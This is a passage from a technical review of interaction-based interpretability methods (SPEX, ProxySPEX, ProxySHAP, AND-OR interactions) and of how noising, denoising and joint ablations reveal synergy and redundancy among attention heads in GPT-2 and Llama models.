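| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

SPEX beats LIME at every length. But in the longest reviews it finds fewer coefficients than words, so most words get no score. It also leaves 29 percent of the variation unexplained, some of which could come from many small coefficients that SPEX cannot separate from noise. On two question-answering tasks with more than 30 words or sentences per input, its fit was between 0.48 and 0.67.

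There is also some evidence that the interactions SPEX finds are real. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. SPEX found a strong fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". A follow-up by Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is only one prompt, but it tests a prediction that would not have followed from single-word scores.

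### ProxySPEX

Twenty thousand runs is still a lot for a large model. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues published later in 2025, needs fewer runs because it adds a third assumption, called hierarchy, that if a large set has an important coefficient, its subsets do too. ProxySPEX has four steps.

1. Draw random masks, keeping each feature with probability one half, and run the model on each.
2. Train gradient boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. These are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees leave.
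3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the original runs by regression, if this lowers the error in cross-validation.

The third step requires no further runs of the model. Consider a tree for the earlier example v = 2a + 4ab + 8abc that splits on a and then on b. It predicts 0 if a is ablated, 2 if only a is intact and 10 if both are. The branch with a intact is 6 + 4y, because its two leaves average 6 and lie 4 to either side. Combining it with the other branch, which is 0, gives half of 6 + 4y plus x times the same half:

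3 + 3x + 2y + 2xy

These are exactly the Fourier coefficients of v for the constant, a, b and the pair ab. For a series of trees, the program adds the coefficients of the separate trees.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on inputs of 60 to 512 words, sentences or image patches. Its surrogate's fit was about 15 to 25 percent better than that of the LASSO, a regression that scores features separately and sets many scores to zero. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three to five times faster overall, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 of the trees' coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set.

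Butler and colleagues tested for hierarchy on 20 film reviews and captioned images on which SPEX had already reached a fit above 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one member of its set at a time and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, more than 80 percent of the smaller sets met this test.

Single features inflate this rate. A single feature's only smaller subset is the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and is nearly always large. If the constant and single features make up 60 of the top 100 coefficients, the rate is at least 60 percent before we count any interactions. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of top coefficients for which every subset is also in the top group. They found that this share stays high, though it falls somewhat as the group gets larger.

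Hierarchy is an old assumption in statistics. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) distinguishes strong hierarchy, in which an interaction requires both of its variables to have their own effects, from weak hierarchy, which requires only one. It gives two classical reasons for the assumption: large single effects are more likely to come with noticeable interactions, and a variable's own effect can be exactly zero only for a particular choice of its zero point.

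The choice of zero point matters a great deal here. An AND gate has no single effects when we write it as ab, with 0 for ablated and 1 for intact. In signs it is

ab = ¼ (1 + x + y + xy)

which is perfectly hierarchical. So hierarchy among Fourier coefficients does not require each component to do something alone. It only requires each to have an effect on average, over the states of the others. XOR fails even this, because in signs it is ½ − ½xy.

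ProxySPEX breaks down on functions like XOR. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten random sets of five features, each with a random coefficient and none of its subsets included. Gradient boosted trees fitted these functions poorly. The training algorithm picks each split by how much it immediately improves the prediction, and for a product of five signs, no split improves the prediction until the tree has split on the other four. SPEX does not rely on hierarchy, so it does not have this particular weakness, which is relevant to a search for hidden triggers.

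### Shapley and Banzhaf scores from deep trees

Thies and colleagues released a related method, ProxySHAP, in May 2026. Like ProxySPEX, it trains boosted trees on random coalitions, but it calculates interaction indices directly from the trees instead of from Fourier coefficients. The number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4^d for a tree of depth d, reaching over a million at depth ten, so ProxySPEX has to limit the trees or discard terms.

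ProxySHAP instead treats each leaf as a small game. Suppose the model's output goes up by 5 in a leaf that requires a and b intact and c ablated. That leaf is

5ab(1 − c) = 5ab − 5abc

so its Möbius coefficients are 5 for ab and −5 for abc. Its Shapley interaction score for the pair ab is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5. Thies and colleagues derived a formula that does this for a leaf of any depth without writing out all the terms, and it works for any index that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients. The time per interaction is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. Two components that never occur on the same path from root to leaf have a score of zero, so the program can skip them.

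Exact scores for the trees are still only approximate scores for the model. Because the indices are linear, however, the error has a simple form:

score of v = score of the trees + score of (v − trees)

ProxySHAP can estimate the last term by applying SHAP-IQ's formula to the coalitions it has already sampled. If the trees fit well, v − trees is small and so is the noise. With enough coalitions, this correction removes the trees' bias entirely. But its variance still grows as n^(k−1), and in larger games it often made the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1), which is about a million for triples among 1,024 heads.

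*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses trees only to choose which Fourier terms matter, then estimates those terms by regression on the real outputs. It needs only the terms for sets with an odd number of members, because the others cancel out of the Shapley value. In the running example, the coefficients of c and abc are both 1, so the Shapley value of c is 2 × (1 + 1/3) = 2.67, the same as before. This shortcut leaves out pairs, so it gives better scores for single components but no interaction scores.

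On 54 data sets, including tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX with few runs and lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ with many, often by a factor of ten or more. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Measuring error requires the true scores, which Thies and colleagues calculated by brute force for up to 25 players. For larger games they had to use models whose interactions they could compute another way, such as tree models, and a tree-based method such as ProxySHAP has an obvious advantage in explaining those. They acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP also did best on models that are not trees, but its accuracy on a transformer with hundreds of players has not been measured.

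The closest test used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words. True scores were unavailable, so Thies and colleagues removed and inserted features in the order implied by the estimated scores and measured how quickly the output changed. ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX for the same computing time. The correction term slowed the calculation about tenfold without improving the result.

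### Sparse AND-OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has made the strongest claims for sparsity. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), Zhang, Ren and Lou use a surrogate that sums AND terms, which apply when every member of a set is present, and OR terms, which apply when at least one is. They selected ten words or phrases from each prompt, ran language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on all 1,024 masked versions, and fitted the terms. They did the same for image and 3D-shape classifiers. Depending on the model, 10 to 79 of the roughly 2,000 possible terms per input were large. The largest 100 terms reproduced the outputs with an R squared of 0.997. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found that the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions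 closely matched language models' outputs on all masked inputs.

The same group's *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network has relatively few large Möbius coefficients if it has no interactions above some order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence does not fall too far when parts are hidden. The proof in the 2026 paper instead assumes that the average output rises smoothly with the number of visible variables. Neither proof depends on the network's architecture. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, which requires sensible answers on partly hidden inputs.

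There are several reasons to discount the figure of 0.997. Zhang and colleagues computed it on the same 1,024 masked inputs that they used to fit the terms, whereas the figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from new masks. They also had about twice as many possible terms as outputs, so many combinations of terms match the data equally well, and their procedure picks the one with the smallest total size. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), an earlier technical note on the method, describes this as a way to boost sparsity. The fit shows how compactly these outputs can be described, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself computes those terms.

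How sparse a function looks also depends on which terms are allowed. An OR of ten inputs takes one OR term, but 1,023 terms if only AND terms are allowed. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR terms are not the only possible description of a network and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), from the same group, cautions that a set of interactions that is faithful by its definition may not explain all the logic among the input variables.

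Kang and colleagues raise the more practical objection that Möbius coefficients amplify noise. A Möbius coefficient of order ten adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs produce an error 32 times as large in the coefficient. A Fourier coefficient averages the same outputs, so its error is 1/32 that of a single output. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier algorithm for finding sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice because of this noise, and they recommend estimating Fourier coefficients and then converting them to AND terms. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025), Zhang's group also warns that a small error in the output can greatly change the extracted interactions, especially those of high order. Their procedure fits a small noise term to remove this error.

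### From words to components

SPEX's results are partly circular as evidence that important interactions are low-order. The BCH code in its experiments can correct five errors, and each feature in a set takes up one correction, so SPEX cannot reliably find sets of more than five features, even when they matter. Zhang and colleagues' method has no such limit among its ten variables, and it does find some higher-order interactions. They trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a data set and compared the interactions in each. More than 70 percent of the single-variable effects appeared in both classifiers, but only about a third of the sixth-order effects did. Medium- and high-order interactions also grew as a classifier began to overfit. High-order interactions therefore do occur, but many seem specific to one training set.

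Nearly all of the evidence for these three assumptions comes from words, sentences, image patches and columns of tables. Butler and colleagues did apply ProxySPEX to attention heads, 96 at a time, but the tests of sparsity and hierarchy above concern inputs. Components may behave differently, because a language model often has to work with short or incomplete text but doesn't ordinarily run with anything like half its heads missing. SPEX and ProxySPEX both remove about half of the players in a typical mask. If that many ablations reduce a model's performance to chance, the coefficients will describe how it fails and may reveal little about how the intact model works.

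Redundancy is a particular problem. Suppose ten heads can each do the same job, so that the output is 1 if any of them is intact and 0 otherwise. The Fourier expansion of this OR has 1,023 equally small coefficients besides the constant, each of size 1/1,024. Random masks would remove all ten heads only once in every 1,024 runs on average, so a surrogate that always predicts 1 would be right on 99.9 percent of held-out coalitions while missing the redundancy.

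## Interaction terms inside activation patching scores

Most studies of model internals patch one component at a time instead of sampling coalitions, and rank the components by how much the output changes. These scores still contain interactions, because the effect of patching a component depends on the activations in the rest of the model during that run.

### Noising and denoising

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts a component's activation from the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean activation. If the behaviour returns,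 that activation was sufficient.

If we count a component as intact when it has its clean activation, noising removes one member from the full coalition and denoising adds one member to the empty coalition. For two components A and B, the logic gates from earlier give these effects of A:

| Rule | Noising A | Denoising A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
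| XOR | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising finds both halves of an AND gate but neither half of an OR gate, because the other half keeps the output at 1. Denoising does the opposite. The last column is the second difference, so comparing noising with denoising measures the interaction.

The order of the layers also affects what denoising finds. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt contains random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

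Comparing denoising with noising measures an interaction only if both use the same pair of activations. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted prompt, with no interactions. Denoising raises the output by 1 and noising lowers it by 1, but zero ablation on the corrupted prompt lowers it by 4. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that neither the patching effect nor the ablation effect limits the size of the other. A disagreement between patching and zero ablation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an interaction.

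### The component and its bypass

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same comparison to a component and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the residual stream at that layer without passing through the component. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads.

Suppose the residual stream is a single number, the sum of what the component writes and what the bypass carries. The later layers square this number. On the clean prompt, the component writes 2 and the bypass carries 3. On the corrupted prompt, both are 1.

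| Run | Component | Bypass | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Noising | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Denoising | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The three quantities are:

denoising effect = denoising run − corrupted run = 9 − 4 = 5

noising effect = clean run − noising run = 25 − 16 = 9

interaction = clean run − denoising run − noising run + corrupted run = 25 − 9 − 16 + 4 = 4

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because it measures what the component contributes while the bypass stays in its corrupted state. They call the noising effect, which most studies report, the natural indirect effect. These names come from causal mediation analysis, where usage varies. Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising.

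Denoising measures the component's effect against a corrupted background and noising measures it against a clean one, so neither gives the one correct score. In an AND gate, a "pure" effect can be zero even for a component the model needs. The average of the two effects, 7 in this example, is the component's Shapley value in a two-player game with its bypass.

Measuring the interaction takes little extra compute. Each component needs two patched runs, and all components share the same two unpatched runs, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need 290 runs for each pair of prompts.

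Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the interaction:

interaction = δ(M)ᵀ H̄ δ(B)

Here δ(M) is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ(B) is the change in the bypass. H̄ is the Hessian of the measured output with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram that has the four runs as its corners. In the example, the changes are 1 and 2 and the second derivative of the square is 2, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The cross terms from gradient-based methods have the same form but use the Hessian at a single point, so they are only approximate. The formula also gives an upper bound:

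size of interaction ≤ length of δ(M) × length of δ(B) × largest curvature on the parallelogram

The largest curvature is hard to calculate for a real transformer. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) derived part of what is needed, a bound on how strongly an attention head's output responds to a small change in one token it attends to. The bound held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais did not combine such bounds across layers and expects that the combined bound would be loose.

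### How much the rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in several models by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular to plural or the reverse | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
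| IOI | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | the starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | the starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the two prompts are nearly the same. The bound predicts this because δ(M) and δ(B) are then small. For six IOI heads, the interaction also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the patch. The correlations weight every head equally, so part of the disagreement may come from changes in the order of heads that have almost no effect.

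Using similar prompts does not solve the problem. On IOI, the four induction heads help detect the repeated name. The noising ranking places all four outside the top 26 when the names are swapped, but ranks one of them second when the names are replaced with unrelated ones. Swapping the names still leaves a repeated name for these heads to detect, so the comparison cancels out much of their effect.

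The disagreement with unrelated names also affects important heads. These are average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | name mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | name mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | backup name mover | +0.48 | +0.11 | −0.37 |
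| Layer 5, head 5 | induction | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

The second name mover in the table ranks second of 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising, where it appears harmful. By contrast, the nine early heads that track the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so patching in a clean activation from one of these heads gives the later heads little useful information. Noising alone would miss several heads that copy the answer, and denoising alone would miss most of those that determine which name to copy.

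The averages also hide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

### Compiled test programs

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers with known circuits. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, produces many of these models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching had any effect.

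Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass can therefore interact only if a later operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. As a result, noising and denoising agree on most of these programs. A method can then score well on the benchmark and still fail on a trained language model, where interactions are common.

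### Patching several components at once

When an experimenter noises a set of components together, the components can also interact with one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the joint effect splits exactly into single effects and one term for every larger subset:

joint drop = sum of single noising effects + sum of x(T) over all subsets T with two or more members

The term x(T) is a Möbius coefficient with its sign reversed, defined over the components removed from the intact model instead of those restored. It has the same form as the OR interaction that *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) uses for input variables. When T is a pair, x(T) is the negative of the second difference for those two components, with every other component intact.

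In the running example, v = 2a + 4ab + 8abc, the single drops add up to 34, but the joint drop is 14. The pair terms are −12, −8 and −8, and the triple term is +8, so the total is 34 − 28 + 8 = 14.

The theorem also applies to circuit evaluation. The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much the output changes. This is a joint patch, so the measured change includes interactions among all the ablated components. It therefore cannot be predicted from scores for single components.

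Vaidyanathan and colleagues demonstrated this with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using activations from prompts with unrelated names:

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Without an interaction, ablating every head would lower the logit difference by 6.19, the sum of the drops from ablating the circuit (4.75) and the other heads (1.44). The actual drop is about 3.67, so the second difference between the circuit and the other heads is about +2.5. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, pushing the model toward the wrong name.

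### Interactions between particular components

A head's interaction with its bypass does not identify which other components are responsible. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative interactions with their bypasses, but this does not show that they duplicate the name movers. As described earlier, three of them have almost no interaction with the name movers, and the fourth, head 6 in layer 10, has a second difference of only −0.10 with them as a group. Finding a backup head's partner requires patching both together or using one of the search methods developed for the purpose.

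All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head have positive second differences, from 0.004 to 0.503. We would expect this from an AND gate, since the S-inhibition heads use the early heads' signal.

All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have negative second differences, from −0.11 to −0.63. The heads do not duplicate each other, although a negative second difference is defined as redundancy. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when the S-inhibition head, head 6 in layer 8, is ablated. Its negative effect is stronger when that head is intact, which makes the second difference negative. We therefore need to know the signs of the heads' separate effects to interpret the sign of their second difference.

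MLP layers show both patterns on the greater-than task. Earlier work described the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small as a chain in which most layers rely on the ones before them. A pure chain would give every pair a positive second difference. The first MLP has positive values with each of the next three, from 0.29 to 0.39. But the second and third have a value of −0.22, so they partly duplicate each other. Ablating them separately lowers the score by 0.37 and 0.52, while ablating both lowers it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate drops.

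Evidence from newer models is limited. Khemais used a greedy patching search to find IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured a nonzero interaction on three of five test cases.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. Besides AND and OR gates, they define ADDER gates, in which each input to a component contributes separately. Noising recovers complete AND gates, denoising recovers complete OR gates, and both recover complete ADDER gates.

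How much of the remaining gate type each direction recovers depends on the search method. Chen and colleagues tested three:

- ACDC removes connections one after another and permanently discards those with little effect. When noising an OR gate, it discards the first input, after which the second has a large effect and stays. The order of the search determines which one survives.
- EAP uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect while all the others are in place, so it finds neither input.
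- Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. It usually keeps one input, because the gate still works and a second connection would make the circuit larger.

Chen and colleagues apply each method in both directions, noising and denoising, which at most doubles the computation. With ACDC, for example, they add the two effects and discard a connection only if the sum is small. To classify connections, they compare the separate circuits from noising and denoising. A connection found only by noising is AND, one found only by denoising is OR, and one found by both is ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size, since otherwise many ADDER connections would appear in only the larger one and be misclassified.

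They checked the labels by removing one or both connections of each gate in GPT-2 small and measuring how much of the gate's effect on the output remained. Their figures use KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Gate | Both kept | First only | Second only | Neither | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
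| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.03 |

These values match the definitions closely, but the check is partly circular because the labels depend on nearly the same measurements. A connection's label depends on whether it has a large effect near the clean state, the corrupted state or both.

The three labels also cannot describe every gate. An input to an XOR gate has a large effect in both directions, so the procedure would label it ADDER. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two circuits cannot identify XOR gates. When three components take a majority vote, single patches miss all of them entirely. Corrupting one component leaves two votes, and restoring one to the corrupted model gives only one vote, so the output does not change in either direction.

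To test whether the combined procedure finds more of the important connections, Chen and colleagues removed each discovered circuit from the model and measured the accuracy that remained. Lower accuracy suggests a more complete circuit. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the results were:

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
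| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

In the removal test, most of the improvement over noising comes from denoising, and adding noising lowers accuracy by only one to three more points. Using both helps when the circuit has to perform the task alone, where the combined circuits did about as well as noising circuits and denoising circuits did worse. Searches with different random seeds also gave more consistent circuits, because chance no longer determined which half of an OR gate survived. However, the IOI knockouts of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are a reason for caution about the removal test, since the components left behind can cause some of the damage.

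Chen and colleagues also applied the procedure to a dataset of harmful responses, removing the circuit that a model used to produce them. The model's accuracy at reproducing the responses fell from 93 percent to 13 percent. It fell only to 29 percent with EAP and 31 percent with Edge Pruning. This is consistent with the worry that a harmful behaviour with two independent routes can survive the removal of one. They did not measure how much the removal damaged the model's other abilities, so some of the drop may reflect general damage.

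## Interactions measured between attention heads

Comparing noising with denoising can show that a head interacts with the rest of the model, but not which other heads it interacts with. Three research groups have used joint ablations to identify those heads. Butler and colleagues sampled random combinations of 96 heads, Aghilar and colleagues tested every combination within a set of ten, and Gong and colleagues removed a known set of heads and looked for others whose effects grew.

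### Random subsets of 96 heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to the outputs of random coalitions, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers as the players, and ran the experiment separately for layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. In each run, they kept about half of the 96 heads, set the others to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions about American history. They scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate for the missing ones, doubling them when 16 of the 32 were left. The 5,000 runs for one group of layers took about two and a half hours on one H100.

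To test whether interactions are useful, they pruned each group to a fixed number of heads, using the fitted trees to choose which ones to keep. They compared this choice with that of an additive model (the LASSO) and with the best of 5,000 random subsets. On 111 new questions, ProxySPEX's choice had the highest accuracy in every case. On a conference poster, Butler and colleagues list the gains in percentage points, without naming the baseline:

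| Layers | 50% of heads kept | 66% kept | 83% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11 | +2 | +4 |
| 14–16 | +6 | +1 | +5 |
| 30–32 | +1 | +3 | +3 |

With 111 questions, the standard error of an accuracy is up to about 4.7 points, and a gain of one point is a single question. Most of these gains could therefore be due to chance. All nine are positive, which is some evidence for ProxySPEX, but weaker evidence than nine independent gains would be, because they all use the same questions.

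The poster also divides the variance of the fitted trees into single effects and interactions:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

A third of the 4,560 pairs among 96 heads are in the same layer. Within-layer interactions account for 40 percent of the interaction variance in the first layers, close to what we would expect if the layer made no difference, and 80 percent in the last layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's outputs, so they can interact only through later computation, such as that layer's MLP.

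The scaling step also creates some within-layer interactions, because removing one head amplifies the others in its layer. If everything after the heads were linear, these interactions would add only about 3 percent to the variance from single effects, so they are unlikely to explain most of the 39 percent. A more serious problem is that Butler and colleagues don't report how well the trees predict accuracy on new subsets of heads. If the fit is poor, the percentages describe the trees better than they describe the model. Butler and colleagues also don't identify which heads interact, or whether the interactions are synergistic or redundant.

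Pruning gains can be smaller where interactions are larger. At 50 percent pruning, the gain is 11 points in the first layers, where interactions make up a fifth of the variance, and one point in the last layers, where they make up half. This is probably because some layers matter more to accuracy than others, so a better choice of heads helps more in those layers.

An additive model may be enough to find important heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated random subsets of all of a model's heads, fitted one coefficient per head and treated interactions as noise. Removing as few as five of the heads they found lowered performance on a target task, such as mathematics, by up to 60 percent and left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. They report that ignoring interactions makes their method much more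 efficient than ProxySPEX on comparable tasks.

But the heads they found were not sufficient, since the model did poorly when they kept only a task's own heads and removed most of the others. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) found that Llama 3 models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, a redundancy that a single coefficient per head cannot describe. It also found that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads.

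### Every combination of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues avoided the need for a surrogate by studying only ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads and three early heads. Two of the early heads, a duplicate-token head and an induction head, help detect the repeated name. The third, a previous-token head, passes on information that induction heads use. They mean-ablated all 1,024 combinations of the ten heads, leaving the model's other heads intact. For each combination, they measured the logit difference between the right and wrong names, averaged over 30 prompts. Doing this for five sets of prompts took 21 minutes on one CPU.

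A pair's synergy and redundancy scores are again its most positive and most negative second differences, here over the 256 coalitions of the other eight heads. These are averages for several kinds of pair:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
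| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The zeros are the most informative entries, because a redundancy score of zero means that the second difference was not negative in any of the 256 backgrounds. A large score is a maximum over those backgrounds and can come from one unusual coalition. The duplicate-token and induction heads have no synergy with each other and the strongest redundancy in the table, as expected if each can supply the signal about the repeated name. Both have almost pure synergy with the S-inhibition heads, which use that signal. This part of the circuit therefore resembles an OR gate that feeds an AND gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' patching results support the AND part, since all their pairs of an early head and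 an S-inhibition head had positive second differences.

In the paper's own figures, pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy, although the paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant. The paper also names the induction head and head 3 in layer 7 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. This conflicts with the table, where the four pairs of that type average 0.380.

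Aghilar and colleagues also looked for heads that a single-head test would miss. Their test leaves one head intact while the other nine are ablated, and they compare the resulting gain with the head's largest gain in any coalition:

| Head | Role | Gain alone | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 11 | previous-token | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | name mover | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Layer 10, head 0 | name mover | −0.24 | 0.78 |
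| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 1.82 |

The test barely detects the first two heads. Aghilar and colleagues also count head 0 in layer 10 as nearly invisible, but its effect (−0.24) is about as large in magnitude as that of one S-inhibition head (0.22).

These results don't apply to activation patching in general. Head 9 in layer 9 had a large denoising effect because denoising inserts an output from a run in which the S-inhibition heads had already directed the head to the right name. In Aghilar and colleagues' test, the head computes its output while the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so they can't direct it to that name.

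The scores depend strongly on which heads count as players. Head 6 in layer 8 has a gain of 0.47 on its own with ten players, but only 0.02 when the analysis includes all 26 heads in the circuit, because the test then ablates 16 more heads. With 26 players, pairs with the same role become slightly more redundant than synergistic. For name movers, redundancy is 0.236 and synergy is 0.203. Testing all 67 million coalitions of 26 heads would take about 2.6 years at the earlier speed, so these scores presumably come from a sample and may miss the true extremes.

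The strongest redundancy in the extension is between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers, with an average synergy minus redundancy of −0.877. The two negative name movers raise the logit difference by more than 1 when the other 25 heads are ablated, but can lower it by 1.5 to 2.0 in other coalitions. This makes sense if the S-inhibition heads steer the negative name movers toward the right name, which the negative name movers then suppress. As in the patching experiments, the negative score does not mean that the heads duplicate each other.

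### Removing a known set first

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for backups to attention heads already known to be important. They measure the effect of ablating each of the other heads, first in the intact model and then with the known heads removed. Ablating a backup should have little effect in the intact model and a larger effect once the known heads are removed.

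The growth in a head's effect includes interactions of every order. Call the known set P and the other head u. As with joint patching, the drop from ablating a group of heads is the sum of a term x(T) for every nonempty subset T of the group. Once P is gone, the effect of u is the drop from ablating P and u together, minus the drop from ablating P alone. Terms without u are in both drops and cancel. What remains is u's own effect, x(u), plus every term that combines u with members of P. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model removes x(u):

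growth in u's effect = sum of x(R and u) over all nonempty subsets R of P

If P consists of the three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one four-way interaction. Measuring the growth doesn't require calculating any of these terms separately. It takes two runs for each head u, plus two runs that all heads share.

For example, suppose the output is 1 if at least one of p, q and u is intact. Ablating one or two of them changes nothing, so every single and pair term is zero. But once p and q are ablated, ablating u lowers the output from 1 to 0. This increase in u's effect, from 0 to 1, is entirely a third-order interaction, so testing pairs in the intact model would not find it.

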